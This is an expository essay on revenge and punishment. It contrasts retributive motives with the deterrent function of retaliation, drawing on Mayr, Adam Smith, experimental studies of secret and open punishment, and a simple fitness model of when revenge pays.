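# Retributive Motives and the Deterrent Function of Revenge

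## Revenge, retribution and deterrence, and two ways of asking why

Revenge is harm that someone does to another person in return for harm that person did to them or their own people. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, count the desire for revenge as a cause of 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide and of 61 percent of school shootings. Explanations of revenge tend to take one of two forms. Some describe what avengers want, which is usually to see the wrongdoer suffer. Others point to deterrence, the idea that a person or animal that hits back suffers fewer attacks later. The two kinds of explanation answer different questions, although people often argue as if they were rival theories.

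Suppose a man learns that his father's murderer will die of a fever that night. He goes to the murderer, tells him who he is, and kills him. Nobody finds out. The killing prevents no crimes, because the murderer would not have lived to commit another and no other would-be murderer will hear of it. The case adapts an example from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, who observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that if our father's murderer died of a fever, the news might soothe our hatred but would not fully satisfy our resentment. We would want him to suffer at our hands, and for that particular crime.

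Real cases are harder to interpret. After Virginia had sentenced the two men behind the Washington sniper killings of 2002, five other states insisted on holding their own capital trials, for their own victims and before their own jurors. An opinion piece in Salon (2013) argued that there was no rational reason for this, since the extra trials would cost millions and might expose errors in the Virginia verdict. A prosecutor could reply that another conviction would still stand if the Virginia one were overturned on appeal. The imagined case of the son at the bedside is more useful because he can give no such practical reason.

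One explanation of the son's revenge is that he wanted the murderer to suffer for what he had done. Another is evolutionary. Over many generations, individuals who answered injuries with harm taught others to leave them alone, so they left more descendants, who inherited the same disposition. If that history is right, it explains why humans can want what the son wanted, even if he never thought about deterring anyone.

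### Motive and function

A motive is what an agent wants to bring about. The son has a retributive motive, the desire that a wrongdoer suffer for the wrong, whatever the consequences. A shopkeeper who prosecutes a thief only to keep other thieves away has a deterrent motive, the desire to punish in order to prevent future wrongs. Many people who punish have both motives.

In biology, a trait's function is the effect that caused natural selection to favour the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A trait can have a function without anyone intending it, and without producing the effect every time.

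Deterrence prevents harm by making would-be offenders expect to suffer if they cause it. Specific deterrence works on the person punished, and general deterrence works on everyone else who learns of the punishment. Killing or imprisoning an offender also stops him from offending again, but by removing his opportunity rather than by changing his expectations. The son's act neither deters anyone nor removes an offender's opportunity.

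Retribution resembles revenge, but philosophers usually try to distinguish them. Stalley (2012), in *Adam Smith and the theory of punishment*, gives the usual reasons. Revenge is personal, so only the injured party and those with ties to them can take it, whereas an official with no connection to the victim and no particular feelings can exact retribution. An avenger needs to see the act as hurtful but not necessarily as wrong, and need not treat the next similar act in the same way. Revenge also has no inherent limit, so a man may kill over a slight, while the gravity of the offence is supposed to limit retribution. The retributive motive can lie behind either revenge or retribution. It is distinct from retributivism, the moral view that wrongdoers deserve punishment apart from any good it does, and a person can have the motive while rejecting that view.

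Most definitions of revenge are based on motive. In *Norms of Revenge* (1990), the social theorist Jon Elster defined it as the attempt, at some cost or risk to oneself, to impose suffering on those who have made one suffer, "because they have made one suffer". The last clause excludes people who hurt an enemy by accident or for money, and it makes the past injury the reason for the act. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke says that revenge is non-instrumental. There is little agreement beyond this. Robert Nozick made pleasure in the other's suffering part of the meaning of the word. *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment* rejects that claim, and an avenger who takes no pleasure in the act does seem easy enough to imagine.

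McCullough and colleagues object to such definitions for a different reason. If revenge brings satisfaction, that satisfaction also needs explaining, and the definitions don't explain it. Biologists often define behaviour by its function instead. Many define cooperation, for example, as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favoured because of that benefit. McCullough and colleagues likewise define revenge as the product of a cognitive system that evolved to deter.

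Defining revenge strictly by its motive excludes a man who retaliates coolly so that his neighbours will fear him. Defining it by its function makes "revenge evolved to deter" true by definition, and would imply that nobody has ever taken revenge if retaliation turned out to have evolved for some other reason. The simpler definition, harm in return for harm, leaves both the motive and the function to be investigated.

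### Proximate and ultimate explanation

The standard vocabulary for the two ways of asking why comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. His *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961) asked why a warbler at Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of the 25th of August. He gave four answers and called them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from its surroundings. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate. And a mass of cold air with northerly winds passed over that day.

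Mayr called the day length, the cold air and the bird's physiological state the proximate causes of the migration. He called the winter shortage of food and the bird's inherited disposition the ultimate causes, which involve a history of natural selection. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, such as a hormone, a feeling, a desire or a learned habit. An ultimate explanation gives the reason natural selection favoured that mechanism. Mayr held that a complete understanding needs both, and that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments about "the cause" if they had noticed that one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate cause.

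Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), divided the field further into four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. We can ask which events and feelings set off revenge, how a child comes to have the disposition, what advantage kept it in the population, and which of our ancestors had it. The first two questions are proximate and the last two are ultimate. Upbringing is therefore a proximate explanation. If a boy in a feuding village learns that an unavenged father is a disgrace, that explains how he acquired the motive but not why human beings can acquire it. Deterrence is a possible answer only to the question about survival value.

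Later critics fault Mayr for separating the two kinds of cause too strictly. This criticism is fair in the case of revenge, since people can notice that retaliation works and teach it to their children, so that its effect becomes one of its causes. But *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, which makes this criticism, still treats Mayr's claim that the two kinds of cause answer different questions and are not alternatives as uncontroversial.

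Hunger is the easiest parallel to the desire for revenge. Animals have hunger because those that felt it ate and survived. But a hungry person wants food, and almost nobody eats dinner in order to maintain their tissues. Nor does hunger go away when someone points out that one more meal will make no difference to their survival. People can also eat for nutrition, as they do on a medical diet, just as they can punish in order to deter, but that doesn't make nutrition the motive behind ordinary hunger.

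One common mistake is to treat the function as a hidden aim, and to say that the son was "really" trying to protect himself and his family, perhaps without knowing it. The evolutionary account does not require an unconscious plan. Saying that the son had one is a further claim about his psychology, and it needs psychological evidence. Mayr insisted that natural selection has no purposes and that adaptations do not result from the purposes of an animal's ancestors, although an individual bird or insect can act purposefully because it carries an inherited program for doing so.

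The opposite mistake is to conclude that, since the son had no thought of deterrence, deterrence has nothing to do with why people take revenge. Mayr illustrates this kind of argument with a passage from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb answered that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even in the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land. He was right about the thyroid, but his discovery identifies the mechanism through which the adaptation works and does not refute the adaptation. The very young tadpole with legs resembles the son at the bedside, because in both cases the mechanism operates where it cannot bring its usual benefit.

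Showing that a motive and a function can coexist removes a bad objection to the claim that revenge evolved to deter, but it doesn't prove the claim. According to McCullough and colleagues, a hypothesis about a mechanism's function predicts that the mechanism will have features suited to that function, and loses support if the mechanism lacks them.

### The watch, the sentinel and the afterlife

Two centuries before Mayr, Smith had made the same separation specifically about punishment. The theorists he opposed mostly justified punishment by its future effects. As Stalley recounts, Plato had the sophist Protagoras liken punishing for the sake of the past to the blind vengeance of a beast, and natural lawyers such as Hugo Grotius agreed that rational punishment should correct the offender or warn others. In his lectures Smith replied that the real source of punishment is the revenge of the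 injured, not regard for the public good. He meant this as a description. Smith wrote that he was inquiring into a "matter of fact", not a "matter of right", namely the principles on which a creature as weak as man actually approves of punishment.

Smith accepted that punishment is useful, because it helps to hold society together, and a society whose members could injure one another freely would fall apart. But he thought philosophers had mistaken this benefit for the reason people approve of punishing, and he used a watch to explain the mistake. The wheels of a watch are all adjusted to point to the hour, and could not do it better if they wanted to, but the intention is the watchmaker's, and a spring moves the wheels. In Smith's terms, the spring is the efficient cause, which produces the motion, and telling the time is the final cause, the end that the motion serves. People keep the two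 apart when they discuss bodies, and do not imagine that food digests itself in order to keep the animal alive. But in discussing minds, he thought, "we are very apt to confound these two different things with one another". When a feeling leads people to do what a wise legislator would have advised, observers credit them with the legislator's reasons.

The watch shows only that something can serve an end without aiming at it. To show that the approval of punishment works this way, Smith needed evidence about what people feel. He observed that everyone hates injustice and enjoys seeing it punished, yet few people have reflected on what society needs to survive. He added that our concern for a murdered man no more comes from concern for society than our annoyance at losing a guinea comes from concern for our whole fortune.

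Smith's best evidence is the case of a sentinel who falls asleep on watch. The laws of war condemn him to death because such carelessness might endanger the whole army. The motive for this punishment is almost entirely the general interest, and Smith thought the execution could be necessary and even just. But he noticed that it always seems too severe. A humane spectator has to make an effort to accept it and would be glad to see the sentinel spared, whereas the same spectator applauds the execution of a murderer and would be furious if he escaped. If people approved of both punishments for the sake of public safety, the two should feel much more alike. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the murderer acted from malice and the sentinel only from negligence, but that difference is Smith's point. How much people resent an act depends on the malice behind it, which need not match how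 much society gains by deterring the act.

Some of Smith's readers have objected that he contradicts himself. He calls the sentinel's execution just, but on his own theory only an injury to a particular person can deserve punishment. Stalley discusses several ways to avoid the contradiction. The dispute is about whether the execution is right, so its outcome doesn't affect the contrast in feeling.

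In his lectures Smith paired the sentinel with a law against exporting wool. The British government had decided that the country could not prosper if wool left it, and made exporting it punishable by death. Ordinary people saw no crime in selling wool abroad, so nobody would help enforce the law, and the government had to settle for confiscating the goods and the ship. A punishment designed purely to deter can therefore fail because people are unwilling to carry it out. The example also involves third-party punishment, which is carried out by people who were not harmed themselves, unlike second-party punishment by the victim. Smith traced both to resentment, which the victim feels directly and onlookers feel by imagining themselves in the victim's place.

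Smith's last example is the hope, which religions also teach, that the wicked who escape justice in this life will meet it in the next. He pointed out that the example of such a punishment cannot deter the rest of mankind, "who see it not, who know it not". The dead offender cannot return to his crimes on earth either. Yet people still want him to suffer, so the wish does not depend on a belief that his suffering will prevent further crimes. The fear of hell may keep the living in order, but the belief would deter them whether or not anyone was ever punished. A person who hopes that a particular murderer is now in torment is not hoping to improve public order. The example does not show how common or how strong the wish is. Smith relied on his sense of what people feel, and psychologists have since tested the question in experiments.

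One sentence of Smith's fits the scheme less neatly. He wrote that a resentful man wants the offender to repent of this very act, "that others, through fear of the like punishment, may be terrified" out of copying him. Taken at face value, this makes general deterrence part of the motive. In the next sentence Smith returns to his usual position, that gratifying the passion tends "of its own accord" to correct the criminal and set an example to the public. The desire may still be more complicated than a wish for the offender's pain, because Smith's resentful man also wants the offender to understand why he is suffering.

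If the people who punish are not aiming at the good of society, something has to explain why their feelings serve it so well. Smith answered that the "author of nature" had not trusted human reason to work out that punishment preserves society, and had instead given people an immediate, instinctive approval of punishment. He compared this with hunger, thirst and sexual desire, which make people pursue the means of survival and reproduction as ends in themselves. The Adam Smith Institute's *The nature of morality* remarks that he was writing a hundred years before Darwin's *Origin of Species* and could credit only providence. Later writers make the same argument with natural selection in place of God.

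Replacing Smith's God with natural selection removes the intention from the explanation. In Smith's version, God aims at the public good even if no human avenger does, whereas selection has no aims. The beneficiary also changes. Smith's God gave people resentment to preserve society, but McCullough and colleagues argue that a taste for revenge spread because it helped the individuals who had it to survive and reproduce. Such a disposition can still be bad for the society around them, as any long feud suggests.

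## What people want when they punish

Psychologists study why people punish by making comparisons like Smith's between the murderer and the sleeping sentinel. They describe a crime to volunteers, change one detail at a time, and see which details change the punishment the volunteers recommend.

Researchers use this indirect method because people are poor at identifying their own motives. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson point out in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002) that people who rate a list of justifications for punishment tend to agree with all of them. Supporters of the death penalty most often say that it deters crime, but when Ellsworth and Ross (1983) gave supporters strong evidence that it does not, the supporters' attitudes stayed the same.

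### Sentences that follow desert

The method needs details that matter to only one of the two aims, retribution or deterrence. Someone who wants offenders to get what they deserve should care how much harm an offender meant to do and whether he had a decent reason. Someone who wants only to deter should care about the chance of detection and about publicity, neither of which changes what the offender deserves. The expected penalty is the severity of the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so if the police solve half of all thefts, a judge must set twice the penalty that would be needed if every thief were caught. Publicity matters because a punishment can only frighten people who hear of it.

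Carlsmith and colleagues first checked whether ordinary people see these connections. They gave 117 Princeton students short descriptions of the two theories and asked them to match details of a crime to each. The students matched the four key details correctly 72 percent of the time.

In the first main study, 336 students each read a short story about a crime. In some stories the offender either embezzled from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In others he embezzled and either passed the money to the company's underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on a lavish life and gambling debts. The stories also described the crime as easy or hard to detect, or as likely to attract wide publicity or very little. On a seven-point scale of severity, the average recommended punishment rose from 4.1 (several months in jail) for the less blameworthy offenders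 to 5.4 (slightly more than a year) for the more blameworthy ones. Blameworthiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the answers. Detection and publicity made no measurable difference.

The students might have overlooked those details, so in the second study, with 329 students, Carlsmith and colleagues made the contrasts stronger and asked about them. These students noticed the contrasts, rating the hard-to-detect crimes at 5.6 for difficulty of detection and the easy ones at 2.8, and they saw an equally large difference in publicity. But they ignored both when they chose a sentence. Their sentences depended on how serious the crime was, whether the offender had a good excuse, and how much moral outrage they felt.

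The third study tested whether people cared about deterrence but had no good way to express that through a prison term. In it, 351 students read about an embezzler who was still at large, and said how much effort the company should put into catching the embezzler and how much into preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention, by 5.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, so they did care about the future. But they wanted more effort on prevention when the embezzler had a selfish motive, but not when the crime was hard to detect. When they learned that the company had caught the embezzler, they again based the sentence on blame alone.

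A defender of deterrence could object that serious crimes are more worth preventing, so a deterrer would also punish toxic dumping more than embezzlement. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that sentences changed even when the offence was always embezzlement and only the motive differed. This mostly answers the objection, though money that reaches underpaid workers does some good, and a deterrer might count that too. Another of their tests avoids this problem. They asked 138 students to sentence a toxic dumper and then offered them two facts that might change their minds. Many more of them raised the sentence after learning that the harm was greater than when the law was written. Learning that the crime was becoming more common had almost no effect, although that is the plainest reason a deterrer could have for a harsher sentence.

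In *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (2006), Carlsmith studied what people want to know before they sentence an offender. He let 42 students choose five times from nine pieces of information, some about the harm and the offender's intent, and others about matters such as how likely he was to offend again and how much publicity the crime had attracted. Jaffe, in *Why people punish*, reports that 97 percent of the students picked retributive information as the most useful. In another experiment Carlsmith handed out the information at random, and according to Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, students who received the retributive kind felt more confident in their sentences. Choosing one item at a time forces people to rank their concerns, which exaggerates the difference between them, but it doesn't explain why they ranked retributive information first.

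People are also indifferent to the chance of detection when they set penalties in money, where deterrence theory gives an exact amount. Some economists argue that punitive damages should make up for the compensation that other victims never win. If a company causes a harm of H in each case but pays in only a fraction p of cases, it should pay H/p whenever it loses. H compensates the victim, and the remaining H × (1/p − 1) is punitive.

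Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, asked 699 jury-eligible residents of Phoenix, Arizona, to set punitive damages in three injury cases. In one, a five-year-old had swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof. The compensation was always $200,000, but the chance that such a victim would receive it was 1 in 5, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Under the optimal deterrence formula, the punitive awards should have been $800,000, $1.8 million and $19.8 million. The participants' average awards, calculated to limit the influence of a few huge ones, were about $1.01 million, $970,000 and $890,000. The awards fell slightly as compensation became less likely, when they should have risen, though the differences were not statistically significant. The participants had been told that punitive damages exist partly to deter.

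### Poor reasoning or a different aim

These results would be weak evidence about motives if people wanted to deter but didn't know how. Carlsmith and colleagues found some signs of this. In their second study, they explained deterrence theory to 96 of the students, including the link with detection, and asked them to sentence the offender again as a deterrer would. The students raised the average sentence from 3.8 to 4.8 regardless of the circumstances of the crime. They seem to have taken deterrence to mean more punishment in general. When the researchers asked them to give the offender what he deserved, the average was 3.7, close to their average before they heard any theory.

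People seem to resist deterrence theory even after studying it. Schkade and colleagues surveyed 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, which teaches the economics of deterrence in the first year. They asked whether the tax authority should impose higher penalties in Utah than in California because it had fewer agents in Utah to catch cheats, and three quarters of the students said no. They also described a judge who cancelled punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue. The judge's reasoning was correct under deterrence theory, but 84 percent of the students disagreed with him.

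But the students may have objected to the tax policy because it treated two equally guilty people differently. Someone can want punishment to deter and still object to punishing one tax cheat more harshly than another just because of where he lives. If that was the students' reason, their view of what people deserve limits how they pursue deterrence, and their answers aren't evidence that they wanted anyone to suffer.

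A better test tells people what a punishment will achieve, so they don't have to work it out. Schkade and colleagues describe one by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov (1993) about companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had injured people. In one case, a higher penalty would lead the company to make safer products. In the other, it would lead the company to stop making the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases. People also didn't reduce the penalty when it was secret and the company was insured and about to close, so that it couldn't affect future behaviour. Ignorance of deterrence theory can't explain these answers, but a habit of setting penalties by rule might.

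People can also reason about prevention, and evidently do so when they don't see an ordinary, intentional crime. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the three researchers who ran the Princeton studies, reports two experiments in which sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but did not depend on how likely the offender was to do it again. The exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour, whom people wanted to lock up to protect others.

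Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people also judge a type of crime differently from a particular offender. Someone thinking about insider trading in general may readily agree that a growing and hard-to-detect crime needs tougher penalties. The same person, when sentencing one trader, may think it unfair to punish him more for a rise in crime that he did not cause. The researchers had not tested this idea, but it would explain how voters can sincerely support deterrence and then choose sentences based on what the offender deserves.

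Poor reasoning therefore explains only part of the pattern. But these people all judged cases on paper, as outsiders, and gave up nothing to do so. Their answers show what they think a fair punishment depends on. A person can recommend a proportionate sentence without wanting the offender to suffer, so identifying the motive behind revenge requires a different kind of evidence.

### Punishment the offender never learns of

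In economic experiments, people often give up their own money to take money from someone who has cheated. *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) describes a problem with reading this as retribution. The cheat normally knows about the punishment, so the punisher may be trying to tell him that he broke a rule or that others disapprove, and that message could improve his behaviour later, even outside the laboratory. To remove this communication confound, an experimenter has to offer people a punishment that its target will never discover.

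Nadelhoffer and colleagues first asked 74 Americans to imagine a game in which one player could destroy up to $2 of another's money. The participants then decided whether to reduce the first player's bonus, at some cost to themselves. Some read that he would know about any deduction, and others that he didn't know he was in line for a bonus at all, but this made no difference to their choices. After a second study of 41 people, the researchers ran a similar game for real money with 180. They set the payments so that a player who destroyed as much as he could would end up with the same amount as everyone else, so a wish for equality gave nobody a reason to punish him. People were again no less willing to punish a target who would never know.

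The finding is weaker than it sounds. Nadelhoffer and colleagues divided the 180 people among five conditions, but the comparison between punishers whose targets would know and those whose targets would not used only two of them. If the groups were about equal in size, that comparison included about 70 people and could have missed a moderate difference.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, used a more sensitive design. They recruited 111 young men in Zurich as punishers and gave each of them the same 54 games, so they could compare each man's choices across every condition. In each game, a punisher, a bystander and a trustee played anonymously. The punisher and the bystander each started with five Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever they handed over by a number between two and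 six. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or a half to one of the two, while a computer decided what he returned to the other. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

Punishment was second-party when the trustee had decided how to repay the punisher, and third-party when he had decided how to repay the bystander. Earlier experiments had compared two-player games with three-player games, so they couldn't separate the effect of being a victim from the effect of having an audience, which also changes how people punish.

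In half of the conditions the punishment was open, and the trustee would learn from a letter whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In the other half it was hidden. The trustee got no letter, and he couldn't work out the punishment from his earnings because he didn't know the multiplier or what the computer had returned on his behalf. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this before they started. They met different people in every game, so a punisher couldn't profit by teaching a trustee to treat him better. At the end the experimenters drew one of the 54 games at random and paid the players what they had earned in it.

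Finally, as a control, the computer made both repayments in some games, so a trustee could end up with a large sum without having wronged anyone. Participants who punished only to deter would treat fair and unfair trustees alike when the punishment was hidden, and those who merely disliked others having more money than they did would punish just as much when the computer had made the choice. Only a retributive motive predicts that participants would punish unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden, but not when the computer was responsible.

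The punishers punished unfair trustees more than fair ones, even in secret. The table shows how much the trustee's repayment affected punishment, measured as Cohen's d, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| | Victims: how often they punished | Victims: how much they spent | Third parties: how often they punished | Third parties: how much they spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
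| Open punishment | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Hidden punishment | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The last figure, for what third parties spent in secret, fell just short of statistical significance. As a retributive motive predicts, victims secretly punished a trustee's own choice more than an identical choice made by a computer in the control condition (0.62 for how often and 0.63 for how much). Third parties made this distinction only when the trustee returned nothing. Being the victim also increased secret punishment, but it did not increase the extra punishment that men gave when the trustee would find out.

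The men spent more on punishing unfair trustees who would find out, even though each franc they spent cost the trustee two francs whether the punishment was open or hidden. This suggests that retribution was not their only motive. They may also have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson for the sake of whoever dealt with him next. But Crockett and colleagues note that learning of the punishment may also hurt the trustee's feelings, in which case a purely retributive man would prefer open punishment too. Spending on hidden punishment therefore gives roughly a minimum for the retributive part of the motive, and the extra spending on open punishment gives a maximum for the deterrent part.

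The men spent less when the punishment was hidden, so they were paying attention to the difference. This counts against the objection that they punished in secret out of habit, because punishment in ordinary life usually sends a message. Other experiments suggest that people know how much the message matters. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that communicates something to the offender but costs him nothing to work as well as one that costs him. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that when offenders misunderstand which kind of punishment they have received, people expect them to act on what they believe. Someone with these expectations would be unlikely to choose a secret fine as a deterrent.

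Later work supports the retributive part of the result more clearly than the rest. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* is the editorial to a set of nine studies from 2022 whose researchers registered their methods before collecting data. In one study, Nockur and colleagues followed the Zurich design and found the most punishment in the hidden condition, where Crockett and colleagues had found less than in the open one. The editorial lists the Zurich experiment among those in which punishment did not depend on whether the offender learned of it, but Crockett and colleagues reported a difference. A combined analysis of the 2022 studies found a small to medium effect in favour of retribution. The exception was a study of children aged about nine, who rated retributive and preventive responses by teachers as equally appropriate. All the samples came from rich Western countries.

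### What people say about their motives

After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the punishers why they had punished. On a five-point scale, the men rated retributive reasons 1.75 on average and deterrent reasons 3.06. The deterrent ratings partly matched the men's behavior, since those who gave higher ratings also spent more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But men who gave retributive reasons higher ratings did not punish unfair trustees any more in secret (a correlation of 0.02).

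This second correlation calls for some caution because most of the men rated retribution near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The significance levels that Crockett and colleagues report also fit a sample of about 45 rather than 111, and with so few people a modest relationship could go undetected. But other studies found a similar mismatch. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found that 133 people from a nationally representative sample sentenced offenders according to what they deserved, but the reasons they gave were unrelated to how retributive their sentences were. A second sample of 125 people rated laws designed to deter as fair in the abstract, then often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied.

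In *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* (2022), Molho and colleagues repeated the first Princeton study with 308 people and everyday offences. How much people wanted to punish depended on the severity of the offence, but not on whether others would observe the punishment. Yet people who said they cared about deterrence were more punitive, while those who said they cared about retribution were neither more nor less so. This resembles the behaviour of the Princeton students who simply raised every sentence when asked to think about deterrence. Some people may say they care about deterrence because it sounds more respectable than wanting more punishment.

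The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. When Carlsmith and colleagues called retribution "deservingness", students in the third Princeton study rated it 5.4 out of 7, ahead of deterrence at 4.7. Carlsmith used the same word in his 2008 surveys because "retribution" has negative connotations. People will readily say that a criminal deserves punishment, but they are less willing to say that they want to hurt someone. An avenger who says he acted to protect others may be telling the truth, but his word alone is weak evidence of it.

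### Loss, suffering and understanding

The retributive motive is a desire that the wrongdoer suffer, and secret fines are incomplete evidence of it. A trustee who never learns of his loss is poorer than he would have been, but he does not suffer from it in any obvious way. People who choose secret fines do want the wrongdoer to be worse off, but they might prefer a punishment that he felt, or one whose reason he understood.

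Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) tried to separate these wishes in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* They paired people online and let one member of each pair, the divider, split 50 tedious tasks between them for equal pay. The experimenters had secretly limited the divider to two options, so the partner always received 40 or 45 tasks and had good reason to feel cheated. The partner then learned that the divider was due a one-dollar bonus, which the partner could leave alone or cut by 50 or 90 cents at no cost.

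Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and the message varied between groups. Without a message, 20 percent of people chose that cut. The share was 26 percent when the message said only that the bonus had shrunk, 41 percent when it gave the reason, that the wrongdoer had been unfair, and 34 percent when it added that the partner had made the decision. Most of the extra people would otherwise have cut the bonus by 90 cents. They let the wrongdoer keep another 40 cents so that he would know why he was losing the other 50.

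Molnar and colleagues conclude that people care directly about what the wrongdoer believes, and that there is very little evidence of a wish merely to make him suffer. They also report that a desire to improve his future behaviour does not explain the result. The conclusion about suffering is too strong for this experiment. The experiment shows that few people would accept a smaller loss for the wrongdoer in exchange for his merely knowing about it, but not that they were indifferent to how he felt. The explanation may itself have been painful to read. Some people also cared about the loss itself, since 43 percent of the group with no message at all chose the 90-cent cut, which the wrongdoer would never know about.

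People can want an offender to understand why he is being punished even when they have no interest in the future, so this wish differs from a wish to reform him. Smith's resentful man wanted the offender to repent of this particular act, and the son at the bedside identified himself to the murderer even though the man had only hours to live. Other experiments have found that victims feel more satisfied when the offender acknowledges why he was punished. On this evidence, many people want the wrongdoer to lose something because of the wrong, and to know that this is the reason.

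### The satisfaction people expect

De Quervain and colleagues (2004) studied people as they punished others for violating a norm, and found activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards. According to Crockett and colleagues, the activity tracked how much material damage the punishment did. This fits the common belief that people enjoy revenge, but it doesn't establish what they want from punishing. The striatum also responds when people anticipate distant benefits, so the activity might reflect the hope of better behaviour later. It sometimes responds to unpleasant outcomes too.

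People may enjoy revenge less than they expect to. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had students play an investment game with someone who urged the others to cooperate and then kept his own money. Only some of the students could fine him. Those who punished him felt worse afterwards than those who had no chance to, although people asked to predict their feelings expected the opposite. The researchers argued that the punishers felt worse because they kept thinking about the offender, while the others moved on.

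The students chose to fine the cheat, and fining him did not make them feel better. This is evidence against Nozick's view that revenge by definition involves pleasure in the other's suffering. The students may still have wanted him to lose the money, since people often want things they don't end up enjoying. A motive that evolved to make people retaliate would only have to drive them to act, whether or not they felt better afterward.

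It is unclear how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Fining a stranger a few dollars in a game differs from killing a man's murderer in a village where everyone expects it, and where neighbours may honour the avenger or start a feud over the killing. Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand argue in *Revenge: A Multilevel Review and Synthesis* (2019) that psychologists should study individual acts of revenge within their cultures, because culture shapes when people retaliate and can in turn be changed by what they do.

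## How retaliation can pay by deterring harm

Revenge is risky for the avenger and rarely restores what he lost. A herdsman who beats the man who stole his goat may break an arm in the fight and never get the goat back. If people partly inherit a tendency to seek revenge, natural selection should have eliminated it unless it brought some later benefit. According to the deterrence hypothesis, avengers were harmed less often afterward because people who had suffered retaliation, or had seen someone else suffer it, looked for easier victims.

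The idea does not depend on human intelligence. Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker, in *Punishment in animal societies* (1995), proposed that many animals retaliate because the individuals they attack become less likely to injure them again. By their definition, a punisher gives up some fitness (success in leaving descendants) to reduce another animal's, and gains more later. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson had already made a similar argument about people in *Homicide* (1988). They searched records of 60 societies and found signs of blood revenge in 57, though they used a generous criterion, counting any society that executed people or whose members merely spoke of wanting blood. The survey shows that the desire for revenge is widespread, but it could have evolved for a reason other than deterrence.

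McCullough and colleagues build on both works. They define revenge as the product of a mental system that evolved to deter harm. Their definition includes withholding a benefit as well as inflicting harm, and extends to responses to harms against one's kin or allies. It covers some acts that deter nobody, such as screaming at a bad driver one will never meet again, but excludes a judge's sentence. It also distinguishes between acts that look the same. Avoiding a cheat is self-protection if the aim is to avoid losing more money, but may be revenge if the aim is to deprive him of a useful partner.

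### When revenge is worth its price

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate when retaliation could benefit the person retaliating. Suppose a thief gains 2 units of fitness by stealing from his neighbour, who loses 1. If the neighbour retaliates, the thief loses 3, and the neighbour loses another 3 through effort and risk of injury.

If the thief expects retaliation with probability p, the theft is worth 2 − 3p to him, so he does better to leave the neighbour alone when p is above 2/3. Suppose he first puts the chance at 1 in 4. The theft is then worth 1.25 to him, and he steals. If the neighbour beats him and he raises his estimate to 4 in 5, he expects to lose 0.4 on average from another theft, and he stops. But if he raises it only to 1 in 2, he still expects to gain 0.5 from the next theft, so the beating doesn't deter him.

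The neighbour loses 3 now if he takes revenge, and revenge cannot undo the theft. Suppose that the thief would otherwise steal from him ten more times, for a total loss of 10. Let q be the chance that one beating pushes the thief's estimate past 2/3 and so stops him for good. Revenge leaves the neighbour better off on average if 10q is greater than 3, which means q must be above 0.3.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the neighbour is much stronger than the thief and loses only 1 by taking revenge, a chance of just over 0.1 is enough. If the same act would also stop ten thefts planned by other people, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If only three thefts were left to prevent, the neighbour would just break even, even if revenge were certain to succeed. Revenge cannot bring the son at the bedside a net gain, because there are no future crimes to prevent.

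These calculations show only that a costly habit of retaliation can spread if victims and aggressors meet often enough and aggressors learn from what happens to them. They don't explain why the thief should believe that the neighbour will accept a loss of 3 again next time, which is the problem of making a threat credible.

### What the aggressor has to learn

If a man steals his neighbour's goats and the neighbour beats him, the beating deters further theft only if the thief draws the right conclusion from it. McCullough and colleagues list what this requires. The thief must keep track of how carefully he needs to treat the neighbour, and weigh what he gained against what he lost. He must also connect the beating with the theft. If he thinks the neighbour beat him only out of drunkenness, he may avoid the neighbour when he is drinking but keep stealing from him. He must treat the beating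 as evidence of how the neighbour will act in future, which is harder if the neighbour retaliates only occasionally. Finally, he must work out which other acts would lead to a beating, or he may stop stealing goats and steal sheep instead.

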